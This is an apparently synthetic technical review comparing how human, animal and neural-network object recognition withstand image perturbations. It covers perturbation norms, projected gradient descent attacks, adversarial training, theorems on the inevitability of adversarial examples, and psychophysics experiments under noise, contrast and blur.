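# How human, animal and machine vision hold up under strong image perturbation

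## What counts as a strong perturbation, and what counts as a failure of recognition?

Object recognition is the ability to tell what kind of thing an image shows, such as a dog, a truck or a bottle. People and other primates do it in a fraction of a second. Artificial neural networks, programs that learn the task from large collections of labelled photographs, have done it well since 2012 and now match people on many test sets. Both fail when an image is blurred heavily enough. But a network can also put an image in a different category after a change too faint for a person to see. Szegedy and colleagues described this in 2014, and it surprised the people who build networks. Researchers call images changed in this way adversarial examples, and have spent more than a decade trying to build networks that withstand them, with partial success.

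People don't seem to have this weakness. The difference may be one of kind, or people may also fail at larger changes that nobody has had the means to search for properly. Much of the dispute is about measurement, including what the size of a change is compared with, how the change is found, and which test defines failure.

### A common scale for changes to an image

A digital colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue. Many networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). Image files usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, called grey levels. A perturbation is any change to these values, so it is also a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each value in the image.

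Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. This is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images when each is treated as a point with one coordinate per pixel value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. An experiment's perturbation budget is the largest perturbation it allows under a stated norm.

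L2 distances are hard to interpret on their own because they grow with the number of values in the image. Dividing by the square root of that number (about 388 here) gives the root-mean-square (RMS) change, a kind of typical change per value, and multiplying the result by 255 converts it to grey levels. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, give three reference points for L2 distance. Two images of this size can be at most 388 apart. A typical pair of photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection for training and testing classifiers, are about 130 apart. Random perturbations up to about 30 leave human recognition intact.

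| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | L2 norm | RMS change (grey levels out of 255) |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1.73 | 1.1 |
| L2 budget of 3 | 3 | 2 |
| L-infinity budget of 4/255 | at most 6.1 | at most 4 |
| L-infinity budget of 8/255 | at most 12.2 | at most 8 |
| L2 budget of 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Typical distance between two photographs | 130 | 85 |
| All black to all white | 388 | 255 |

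Benchmarks usually use budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of images of 32 by 32 pixels. It also ranks CIFAR-10 networks at an L2 budget of 0.5. Because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, this budget allows an RMS change of 2.3 grey levels, slightly more than the 2 grey levels in the table for a budget of 3 on a large photograph.

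RMS change is still a crude measure. An L2 budget of 30 allows the whole photograph to be brightened uniformly by 20 grey levels, which would bother hardly anyone. It also allows noise of the same average strength, or switching about 300 pixels from black to white, enough for a solid patch of 17 by 17. (An L-infinity budget of 8/255 rules out the patch.) These changes are the same size but affect viewers very differently, so we can conclude little from a perturbation's size without also knowing how it was chosen.

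### Random, worst-case and targeted changes

The simplest perturbations to choose are untargeted distortions such as noise, blur and lowered contrast, which are not designed against a particular viewer or network. Experimenters measure their average effect by applying them to many images and counting correct answers. An adversarial perturbation is instead found by searching an allowed set of changes for the one that does the most harm. Croce and colleagues define the corresponding score, robust accuracy, as the share of images on which the classifier stays correct under every perturbation in the allowed set.

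The results of these two tests can differ enormously. A budget defines a ball around the original image in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Random noise samples a few points in the ball, while robust accuracy depends on all of them. A system can pass every random test that is practical to run and still fail on another image close to the original. So comparing people under random noise with networks under a worst-case search shows very little, even when the budgets match.

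Adversarial perturbations also differ in their goal. The attacker may want any wrong category, which is called an untargeted attack, or one chosen beforehand, which is called a targeted attack. The term "untargeted" is misleading, because such an attack is still designed against a particular system and has nothing to do with ordinary noise. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) give an example of targeted attacks in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* They tested a standard network, meaning one without any defence against such attacks, on a photograph of bananas in which each pixel value could change by at most 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels. Depending on the perturbation, the network classified the bananas as a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile. Wichmann and Geirhos also point out that a targeted attack is trivial if large enough changes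 are allowed, because the attacker can replace the bananas with a picture of a crocodile.

### How the search works

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the centre of both attack and defence. It relies on a loss, a number that is low when the network gives the correct category a high probability and high when it does not. The network's equations also yield the gradient of that loss, a list showing how much the loss would rise for a slight increase in each of the 150,528 values. The attacker then proceeds like this:

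1. Start from the original image, or from a random point inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image.
3. Take a small step that raises the loss. Under an L-infinity budget, this usually means moving every value up or down by the same small amount, according to the sign of its gradient.
4. If the total change now exceeds the budget, project it back. For L-infinity, cut each change down to the cap; for L2, shrink the whole perturbation until its length equals the budget.
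5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, for the L-infinity case,

x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign( ∇L(x(t), y) ) ],

where x(t) is the image after t steps, y the correct category, α the step size, ∇L the gradient of the loss and Π the projection. (The attacker climbs the loss, which amounts to descending its negative; hence the name.) For a targeted attack, the attacker puts the desired category in place of y and steps the opposite way, so that the loss for that category falls. Gaziv and colleagues ran 200 steps for an L2 budget of 0.1 and 2,000 steps for a budget of 50.

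There is decent evidence that PGD comes close to finding the worst-case perturbation, at least among methods that use gradients. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. An isolated, much worse perturbation could still exist that no run reached, and computing the worst case exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. RobustBench therefore scores networks with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, two of which are variants of PGD and one of which works without gradients. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out that the resulting score is still only an upper bound on robustness, since a stronger attack may be found. Measurements of human robustness are also upper bounds, and probably much looser ones, because the searches for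 perturbations that fool people have been much weaker.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training uses PGD during training. For each batch of training photographs, the trainer runs the attack against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, keeping the original categories as the correct answers. Mądry and colleagues write this as a two-layer problem in which the trainer chooses the weights that minimise the average loss after an attacker has maximised the loss on each image within the budget.

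Adversarial training helps, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong networks that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255. The best classifies 79.7% of unaltered images correctly and 62.3% under AutoAttack, while the weakest scores 71.0% and 42.2%. Across the wider set of robust ImageNet networks in *VanillaBench* (2026), robust accuracy ranges from 26% to 64% and accuracy on unaltered images from 50% to 84%. The best standard network in that comparison classifies about 94% of unaltered images correctly. When each value can change by at most 4 grey levels, even the most robust network misclassifies more than a third of images, including those it gets wrong without any change.

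ImageNet has 1,000 categories, including over a hundred dog breeds. A switch from one terrier breed to another counts as a failure in these scores, although most people would say "dog" both times. This affects any comparison with people.

### What the attacker can get at

PGD uses the network's gradient, which the attacker needs the weights to compute. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack with full knowledge of the system white-box and one with little or no knowledge black-box. Grey-box attacks lie between, for instance when the attacker knows the network's design but not its weights. A black-box attacker may still be able to submit images and see the network's scores, or only the category it chooses. The better query-based methods succeed with fewer than a thousand queries.

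A transfer attack needs no queries to the target. The attacker runs PGD on a surrogate, a network whose weights are available, and tests the result on the target. How well this works depends heavily on the surrogate. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, made perturbations of up to 16 grey levels per value on several surrogates and tested them on other networks. Adversarially trained targets kept 48% accuracy when the surrogates were standard networks, but only 13% when the surrogates were also adversarially trained. Standard targets kept 33% and 27%, respectively. A failed transfer may therefore mean either that the target is robust or that the surrogate was a poor stand-in for it.

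This ambiguity is hard to remove with human targets. Nobody can compute a gradient for a person, and Wichmann and Geirhos add that human answers vary from one trial to the next and depend on what came before, which would hamper a query attack too. Transfer is therefore the practical option. Because the network used to guide the perturbations is at an obvious disadvantage, Gaziv and colleagues sensibly conclude that the fair comparison for a person is a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, which also receives the perturbations by transfer.

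### Measuring what people see

A network outputs a category whenever it receives an image. To get a comparable answer from people, experimenters use forced choice, in which the viewer sees an image and must pick one category from a fixed list. This pick is the category report. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, offered sixteen everyday categories, Gaziv and colleagues nine kinds of animal, and Reznik and colleagues two labels per image. To make networks choose from the same sixteen categories as people, Geirhos and colleagues added up a network's probabilities for all the fine-grained ImageNet classes under each everyday category and took the category with the highest total as its choice.

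The number of answer options determines the chance level, the score expected from blind guessing: 50% with two options, about 11% with nine, and 6.25% with sixteen. Raw percentages are therefore not comparable between studies with different numbers of options. A score of 60% is a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score in a two-option task, but more than half of the way in a sixteen-option task.

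Viewing time matters as well. Geirhos and colleagues showed each image for 200 milliseconds, about the length of one eye fixation, and followed it at once with 200 milliseconds of noise, called a mask. The mask limits how long the brain can keep processing the image through feedback from later visual areas to earlier ones. Most classifiers have no such feedback, so the restriction is meant to make the comparison fairer. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (Kul and Wills, 2026), viewers in a ten-way task with clear photographs and masks scored 92% at 200 milliseconds and 86% at 50. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* reports that masking lowered accuracy on manipulated images that were already hard and had no significant effect on easy ones. So masks reduce accuracy most when perturbations are strong, and results with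 a mask probably understate what people could do with more time. Gaziv and colleagues showed images for 200 milliseconds without a mask, and Reznik and colleagues set no time limit.

People also sometimes get even obvious images wrong because they blink or press the wrong button. Psychologists call the frequency of such errors the lapse rate, and *ASTEROID*, a 2019 paper on a clinical vision test, puts realistic values between 0.1% and 10%. Gaziv and colleagues estimated each participant's lapse rate by mixing in trials that showed only a blue circle or triangle, then corrected the other answers for it. Without such a correction, these errors look like effects of the perturbation.

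The psychometric function ties these quantities together. In the form that Prins and Kingdom (2018), in *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research*, give, the proportion of correct answers at signal strength x is

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · F(x),

where γ is the chance level, λ the lapse rate and F an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Plotted against the strength of a perturbation instead of a signal, the curve falls, from 1 − λ down to γ. Its threshold is usually the strength at which accuracy has dropped halfway; in a nine-way task with a lapse rate of 3%, that means 54% correct. Its slope tells whether recognition fades gradually or collapses within a narrow range. A single accuracy figure at a single budget gives neither.

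Some experiments record brain activity instead of asking for a report, mainly from inferior temporal cortex (IT). *Neural correlates of visual learning and object representation in inferior temporal lobe* (Eldridge and Sugase-Miyamoto, 2025) places IT at the top of the brain's pathway for object identity. IT neurons respond to complex combinations of features, and monkeys with large IT lesions in both hemispheres struggle to make fine distinctions between objects (*Object recognition in primates*).

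### Noticing a change and changing one's answer

Talk of "fooling" people conflates two questions, whether they can see that an image has been altered and whether the alteration changes the category they report. Each has its own threshold. Random noise with an RMS change of 20 grey levels is visible as grain in a photograph of a dog, but people still report a dog. Conversely, viewers in the experiments above see the perturbed image without the original, so someone might report a bird and never suspect that the photograph originally showed a dog. For networks, usually only the second question arises, because an ordinary classifier has no output for indicating that an image has been altered.

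A changed report can mean more than one thing. The viewer no longer recognizes the object if answers scatter across the list and accuracy falls to chance. Answers concentrated on one wrong category suggest that the viewer sees something else, which is a much stronger effect and the goal of a targeted attack. Forced choice blurs this distinction a little, because a person who sees a meaningless smear, or half a dog and half a bird, still has to choose a category. Reznik and colleagues addressed this by having participants mark each answer as certain, hesitating or a guess.

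All these scores depend on the assumption that the original category is still correct. Croce and colleagues say that researchers choose the benchmark budgets so that the true label should stay the same. That is easy to accept at 4 grey levels, but at larger budgets the perturbed image may show something else, in which case a changed answer is not an error.

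## Must every recognition system fail at some perturbation strength?

Wichmann and Geirhos remark that an attacker with a large enough perturbation budget can swap the bananas for a crocodile, which amounts to a proof that practically every recognition system fails at some strength. If a classifier gives at least two different answers, then for any image there is a nearest image that gets a different answer, and an attacker whose budget covers that distance can change the answer. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it holds for people and monkeys as well as for networks.

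Two photographs, such as one of bananas and one of a crocodile, are typically an L2 distance of 130 apart. Their average is then 65 from each, an RMS change of 43 grey levels. Any answer to this blend is wrong for at least one of the originals, so a system that recognises both photographs must change its answer for at least one of them within that distance. The same is true of a person who answers "banana" on some trials and "crocodile" on others, because each answer is still wrong for one of the originals.

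One exception is a system that always gives the same answer, since no perturbation can change it. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) describes a collection of 95% dogs and 5% cats, on which a classifier that always answers "dog" is both accurate and very robust. A system that may abstain is a partial exception, because the smallest perturbation that changes its response may only make it abstain, which need not count as a mistake. If its only answers are "banana" and "don't know", no perturbation can make it answer "crocodile". An attacker could still make it useless by pushing images into the "don't know" region, as *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) points out.

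The replacement argument gives only an upper bound on the strength needed to change a system's answer, and the true figure could be a hundredth of that. It also doesn't show that the changed answer is an error, which a later section discusses. A more interesting claim is that every system must fail at distances far smaller than those between photographs. Several theorems seem to prove this.

### Why a small region can be close to almost everything

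The theorems rely on isoperimetry, the study of how little boundary a region of a given size can have. In *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, Dohmatob (2020) traces much of the earlier work to the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality.

Suppose that images were lists of n random numbers, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A classifier answers "crocodile" on some region of this space, and a random image falls in that region with probability p. The inequality gives the least possible share of images within a distance ε of the region:

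share within ε ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + ε ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a single normal number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If p is 1%, then Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.33. So at least half of all images lie within 2.33 of the region, and at least 99% lie within 4.65.

The number of dimensions, n, does not appear in the formula, but it determines how long the images are. Each of an image's n values adds 1 on average to its squared length, so a typical image with 150,528 values has a length of 388. A perturbation of 4.65, about 1.2% of that length, is enough to move almost any image into the "crocodile" region, whatever the region's shape.

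Among all regions with a given probability, a half-space, meaning all points on one side of a flat cut, has the fewest images close to it. If the axes are rotated so that the first is perpendicular to the cut, the 1% half-space consists of the images whose first number is below −2.33. A typical image has a first number near 0, and only that number has to change to move the image into the half-space, whatever its other 150,527 numbers are. Adding dimensions increases the length of the images as vectors but doesn't move the cut any farther away.

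Making the region smaller adds little protection. If "crocodile" is the answer for only one image in a million, half of all images are still within 4.75 of the region and 99% are within 7.1. This suggests that targeted attacks should need only slightly larger perturbations than untargeted ones. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, proved a version of this and tested it on real networks. Choosing the target category increased the perturbation needed only modestly, and the increase shrank as image resolution rose.

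Random noise is a poor test of how close a boundary is, because a random step of length 4.65 spreads over all 150,528 axes and moves the image by only about 0.01 along the axis that matters. If the boundary of a person's "dog" region were flat, correct answers under random perturbations with an L2 norm of 30 would rule out only boundaries closer than about 0.08.

### Three results about every possible classifier

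Real pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so images lie in a cube rather than following a Gaussian distribution. Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar inequality for the cube. If images were spread evenly over it, at least half of them would lie within an L2 distance of 0.93 from any region that fills 1% of the cube, and at least 99% would lie within 1.86. For a photograph-sized image, a distance of 1.86 is an RMS change of 1.2 grey levels.

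Actual categories are not spread evenly, so the theorem includes a correction. Take a category to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and draw a random image that truly belongs to it. With probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

the classifier either gets this image wrong already or changes its answer within an L2 distance of ε. (The paper prints −2πε² in the exponent, but its own lemma yields −πε².) The number U is the category's highest probability density, compared with an even spread. It equals 1 if the category is spread evenly over the whole cube and 1/V if it is spread evenly over a fraction V of it. With U = 1, a distance of 1 is already enough for more than 99% of images. At a distance of 10, the theorem still applies to nearly all images even if U is as large as 10¹³⁰.

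That allowance is tiny in 150,528 dimensions. Suppose we know only that a category's pixel values all lie in the darker half of the range. The category then fills a fraction 1/2ⁿ of the cube, so U is about 10⁴⁵³¹³, and the formula gives no guarantee until ε exceeds 182, which is large enough that the attacker could have swapped in a different photograph. Whether the guarantee is useful therefore depends on U, and nobody knows its value for photographs.

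Dohmatob took another route, for two categories that occur equally often. Earlier results mostly started from a classifier's existing mistakes and showed that other images must lie close to them. Dohmatob's bounds also cover a classifier that makes no mistakes on unaltered images. The idea is to pair each image of one category with an image of the other. If the two are within the budget of each other, the classifier must lose at least one of them: either it already gets the second image wrong, or an attacker can turn the first image into the second. For categories whose images cluster around a centre, this leads to

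error under attack ≥ 1/2 − α( (ε − D)/2 ),

where D is the distance between the two centres and α(t) is an upper limit on the share of each category's images that lie farther than t from their centre. The formula holds only once the budget ε is at least D. As the budget grows beyond that, every classifier ends up no better than a coin toss.

This is the replacement argument averaged over two categories, and it has the same weakness. If typical photographs are 130 apart, they lie roughly 92 from their common centre, so even with D at zero the formula limits accuracy only at budgets above about 184. The blending trick gives a limit at a smaller budget. If half of the pairs are less than 130 apart, then at a budget of 65 every classifier, human or artificial, gets at least a quarter of the images wrong. This seems to be the most that such simple arguments can establish about real photographs,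 and at that budget the image is an equal blend of banana and crocodile.

In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) count every possible pixel array once, making no assumption about which images are likely. They call a category interesting if it contains at least one array but no more than half of all arrays. At most one category can be larger than that. They treat two arrays as neighbours if they differ in a single value, and use a known result on how fast sets of such neighbours grow. It follows that only a few arrays in an interesting category can be far from its edge, because otherwise the category would have to contain more arrays than it does.

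Their formulas apply to any possible classifier. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 levels per value, they imply that an attacker can change the answer for more than 99% of the arrays in any interesting category by altering 633 of the 150,528 values. An L2 perturbation of 6.3 is also enough. That is an RMS change of about 4 grey levels, close to the budget at which RobustBench ranks ImageNet networks.

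### Do these theorems bind human vision?

Dai and Gifford argue that every recognition system must fail at some perturbation strength. To treat a person as a classifier, they imagine someone in a room who sees an image on a monitor and either picks a label or declines to. A computer stores each answer so that the same image always gets the same response. Most pixel arrays look like static on an untuned television, so the person will leave at least half of them unlabelled. Because the labelled arrays make up at most half of the total, together they qualify as an interesting category, and a small perturbation can turn more than 99% of them into arrays that the person would not label.

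The mathematics is correct, but it has little bearing on how people see photographs. "More than 99%" is a share of all the arrays that a person would label, with each counted equally. Most arrays in which someone could make out a parachute are very noisy, with the parachute only just visible, because each clean photograph has an astronomical number of such versions. It is unsurprising that a small change can hide a parachute that was barely visible. The photographs people actually look at fit easily into the remaining 1%.

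Dai and Gifford connect their result to line drawings, which change few pixels but carry a lot of meaning. They show that the outline of a parachute is easy to see when laid over either a photograph or random static. But drawing a parachute on a photograph adds an object without removing the one that was there. And 633 values make up only 211 pixels, enough for a thin line slightly shorter than the image is wide. Drawn in black on white, that line has an L2 norm of 25, four times the 6.3 in their L2 bound. They acknowledge that line drawings can be large in the L2 norm, and leave for future work the question of which small L2 changes people are sensitive to.

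A very simple classifier shows how much the perturbation needed to change its answer depends on the images. It labels an image "dark" if the average pixel value is below one half and "light" otherwise. Dai and Gifford use this rule to prove that their bound on the number of changed values is nearly the best possible. The average of random static is extremely close to one half, so the typical array lies only about 0.3 from the boundary in L2 distance, an RMS change of 0.2 grey levels. If the images instead come in two kinds, one with all its values in the darker half of the range and one with all its values in the lighter half, typical averages are 0.25 and 0.75, and an attacker needs an L2 distance of 97 to change the answer. The necessary perturbation grows more than 300-fold, although the classifier and the number of dimensions stay the same.

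So the theorems cover biological classifiers in principle, but they imply failure at small distances only for images that are spread out over the space of pixel arrays. Photographs are not spread out in this way, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, edges continue, and surfaces have consistent textures. Shafahi and colleagues similarly conclude that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is ill-posed. Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how the perturbation is measured.

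The theorems are therefore compatible with what Wichmann and Geirhos call the crocodile conjecture. They believe that no perturbation within 0.01 per pixel value, the budget that fooled their standard network, can make people see a crocodile in the bananas. They think this because human recognition relies heavily on shape, and such small changes cannot alter an object's outline much. They admit that the answer is strictly speaking unknown and describe a test that could prove them wrong, in which viewers would look directly at the image for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and then choose between "banana" and "crocodile". No isoperimetric theorem settles the question, because photographs are not spread out and the bound that Shafahi and colleagues prove for the cube guarantees almost nothing at L-infinity budgets as small as the conjecture's. Only experiments can show how sensitive people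 are, and later sections describe them.

### How spread out are real images?

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, measured how real images are distributed in several standard collections. They started from the kind of theorem that assumes a classifier already makes some mistakes. The images it gets wrong form an error region, and an attacker succeeds on any image close enough to that region. If images were spread out, even the best-placed error region would be close to nearly all of them, so the researchers looked for an error region that is far from many images.

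Their method for L-infinity budgets starts by finding dense clusters of similar training images. It draws a box around each cluster and treats everything outside the boxes as the error region. Then it enlarges the region by the budget and counts how many test images the enlarged region contains. The results for CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs, were as follows:

| Largest change per value | Test images in the error region | After enlarging it by the budget |
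|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 5.7% | 8.1% |
| 4/255 | 6.1% | 13.7% |
| 8/255 | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| 16/255 | 5.3% | 28.8% |

The contrast with the theorems is even clearer with L2 budgets. At a budget of 0.98, an RMS change of 4.5 grey levels for these small images, they found a region that grew from 5.1% to only 6.6%. If the images had been spread evenly over the cube, any region of that size would have grown to at least 80%, by the inequality of Shafahi and colleagues.

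Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their regions with the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network misclassified 1.2% of unaltered images and 10.7% of attacked ones, while a region with a similar starting size grew to 8.3%, so the network was already near the estimated limit. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network's error rose from 12.7% to 53.0%, while a slightly larger region grew from 14.2% to only 29.2%, so high-dimensional geometry does not account for the difference.

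The measurements show that the known theorems don't rule out much more robust classifiers for photographs. The researchers found regions where a classifier's errors would do little harm to its robustness, but they acknowledge that they did not find a classifier whose errors are confined to those regions, and that training one might be very hard or even impossible.

Pal and colleagues approached the problem from the opposite side and asked what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists. Their answer is that at least one category must be localised, which means that nearly all of its images lie in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. (They call such data concentrated. This is confusing, because "concentration of measure" is the usual name for the isoperimetric effect that makes spread-out data vulnerable.)

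The proof relies on the fact that almost all the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its surface. For example, reducing the radius of a ball in 150,528 dimensions by 1% leaves about 10⁻⁶⁵⁷ of its original volume. An image is safe from an attacker only if it lies deeper inside its category's region than the largest change the attacker can make, and hardly any of the region's volume is that deep. Most images can therefore be safe only if most of them lie in that tiny part of the region.

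Localised data are not enough for robustness, because two categories could occupy the same tiny region, so Pal and colleagues also require the categories to be well separated. If the regions that contain nearly all the images of each category hardly overlap even when enlarged by twice the budget, then a robust classifier exists. It gives each category's label to everything within the budget's distance of that category's region. The dark and light images above meet this condition. Pal and colleagues construct other examples, including one on a sphere where the density of one category has no upper limit. The bound of Shafahi and colleagues gives no information there, and a flat boundary between the categories is robust.

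Pal and colleagues also cite human vision as evidence that theorems deriving vulnerability from existing mistakes give somewhat loose bounds. People make some mistakes on unaltered images, for instance when a badly written 5 looks like a 6, yet they seem very robust to small L2 perturbations, which those theorems would not lead one to expect. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that people are robust in the worst case, which nobody had measured properly. The measurements on CIFAR-10 are better evidence for the same conclusion because they do not depend on human performance.

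In a newer study, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution images step by step, which changed the number of dimensions but kept the content the same. As resolution rose, the image categories became more localised, and the volume they occupied fell exponentially. The impossibility theorems assume the opposite, and a robust classifier can exist only if categories are localised in this way. Yet the smallest perturbation that fooled the networks at a given rate shrank steadily as resolution rose, both in standard networks and in ones designed to be more robust. The researchers do not identify the cause, which may lie in how the data and the geometry interact or in how the networks are built.

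An older experiment by Shafahi and colleagues suggests that training strongly affects how vulnerable a network is. They enlarged the MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. This adds dimensions but no information, and they proved that the best achievable robustness, measured by RMS change, stays the same. Networks with ordinary training nonetheless became far more vulnerable on the larger images. Adversarially trained networks could withstand twice the L2 perturbation when the image width doubled, as the theory requires. So at least in this case, the extra weakness came from the training and was avoidable.

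The same researchers also compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels with the photographs of CIFAR-10. Both have about 3,100 dimensions and ten categories, but the networks were far more vulnerable on the photographs, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of photographs, which spreads them out more and lowers U. If so, photographs have a stricter limit than digits, though the work of Mahloujifar and colleagues suggests that the networks of the time were still well short of it.

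*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep-learning theory, considers whether the isoperimetric theorems about spheres explain adversarial examples in practice and reasonably concludes "likely not by itself". It also describes learning problems in which a robust classifier may exist but the available algorithms may not be able to find it. If classifying photographs is such a problem, networks could remain fragile even though the geometry of images does not require it, and a visual system that learned differently could be more robust.

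### Most convolutional networks, before training

One can also prove vulnerability by making assumptions about the classifier instead of the images. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) did this in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. Convolutional networks, long used for recognition, apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. The theorem covers untrained networks that use the sign of a single output number to choose between two categories. "Most" in the title refers to a random draw of the weights.

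They show that, for any fixed input with values of at most 1, a single step along the gradient changes the network's answer with a probability of at least 95%. The length of this step stays constant as images get larger, while the length of a typical image grows with the square root of the number of its values. The perturbation therefore shrinks relative to the image, and for 150,528 values it is on the order of 1/388 of the image's length. The proof does not specify the constant, so we cannot convert the step length into grey levels.

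The argument is easy to follow in outline:

1. With random weights, the output for the given image is probably close to zero, say within a of it.
2. The gradient at that image probably has a length of at least C, so the output changes quickly in some direction.
3. Anywhere within a distance of 2a/C of the image, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most C/3.

The slope therefore stays at or above 2C/3 when following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C. Over that distance the output changes by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so its sign flips and the answer changes. Most of the technical work is in proving the third point, which requires that no convolutional layer stretches its input too much.

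*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) had also applied isoperimetry, but to rotations. If the first layer's weights are random and have no preferred direction, rotating the input has the same effect as drawing new weights. The network gives each of its two answers to a sizeable share of the rotated versions of an image, and any two sizeable sets of rotations are close to each other. This proof also covers ReLU networks, the most familiar kind, which the 2026 theorem excludes because it needs smooth activation functions. But the 2026 theorem shows that a smaller perturbation is enough and gives a way to find it.

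Neither result assumes anything about the images, so the objection that photographs are localised does not apply. The 2026 proof requires a fixed number of layers, none much wider than the one before. The number of channels, including at the input, must also grow with the logarithm of the number of positions, whereas a colour photograph has three channels at 50,176 positions. The main limit is that the networks are untrained, and nobody uses untrained networks for recognition. Training moves the weights far from a random draw, and adversarial training does so specifically to remove this weakness. Daniely mentions proofs by others for trained networks, but only for those with two layers.

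The 2026 theorem does make it less surprising that standard networks are so fragile. Before training, a small change to almost any image is enough to change their answer, and ordinary training does nothing specifically to correct this. The same conclusion doesn't follow for people, because the proofs depend on weights that treat all directions in the space of images alike. There is no reason to think that the visual system starts out that way, let alone that it stays that way after years of looking at the world.

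## How fast does recognition fail under noise, blur and other undirected damage?

Undirected damage allows the most direct comparison between people and networks, because it isn't designed to fool either and both can be shown the same images. In the first careful comparisons, in 2017 and 2018, people were far more robust. By 2025 the best networks matched or beat people on most kinds of damage, though they still got different images wrong than people did.

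### The early curves

Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) ran an early version of the sixteen-category experiment in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*. They tested three networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16) and, for most distortions, five people. On each trial, people saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then a mask, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. Nobody saw the same photograph twice in an experiment, and the distortion strengths came in random order, so viewers could not prepare for a noisy image.

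For the noise test, the researchers converted photographs to greyscale, lowered their contrast to 30% and added a random value between −w and w to each pixel. This noise has an RMS of w/√3, or about 15 grey levels for w = 0.1. At that strength, people's accuracy fell only from 80.5% without noise to 75.1%. VGG-16 was more accurate than people without noise, but it fell from 89.9% to 44.0%. GoogLeNet fell from 81.7% to 34.0% and AlexNet from 70.0% to 19.3%.

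The researchers also looked for the noise that brought each network down to the same accuracy as people, to within five percentage points. Converted to RMS grey levels, the results were:

| Accuracy | People | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 46% | 52 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| About 17% | 88 | 28 | 22 | 15 |

The 88 is slightly too high, because about a sixth of the pixels hit pure black or white at that strength. People could tolerate three to six times as much noise as the networks, but accuracy fell at a similar rate in both. Going from 46% to 17% took 1.7 times as much noise for people and 1.7 to 1.9 times as much for the networks. This comparison is rough, with only two points per curve, but it suggests that recognition failed at lower noise levels in these networks than in people, though not more abruptly.

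These thresholds apply to low-contrast images. The same noise would impair recognition less in a full-contrast photograph, which fits the estimate that people can tolerate random perturbations up to an L2 norm of about 30, or 20 grey levels.

Once the networks failed, their answers were less like people's. At 52 grey levels of noise, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of all images and GoogLeNet for 86%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5%. People who could no longer recognise the object spread their guesses over the sixteen categories. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the networks treat noise as part of the object's texture, whereas people see it as a layer in front of the object. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

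The accuracy gap between people and networks was much smaller when contrast was lowered. At full contrast, people, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet all scored between 91% and 94%. At 1% contrast, people and two of the networks were at chance, while VGG-16 scored 17.5%.

A larger follow-up shows roughly where human recognition gives out. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, left out of their scores every strength at which the average person got fewer than 20% of images right. From the strengths they dropped and kept, we can read off where people cross that line:

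| Distortion | People score at least 20% | People score below 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise (RMS, at 30% contrast) | 52 grey levels | 88 grey levels |
| Contrast | 5% | 3% |
| Gaussian blur (standard deviation, image 224 pixels wide) | 10 pixels | 15 pixels |

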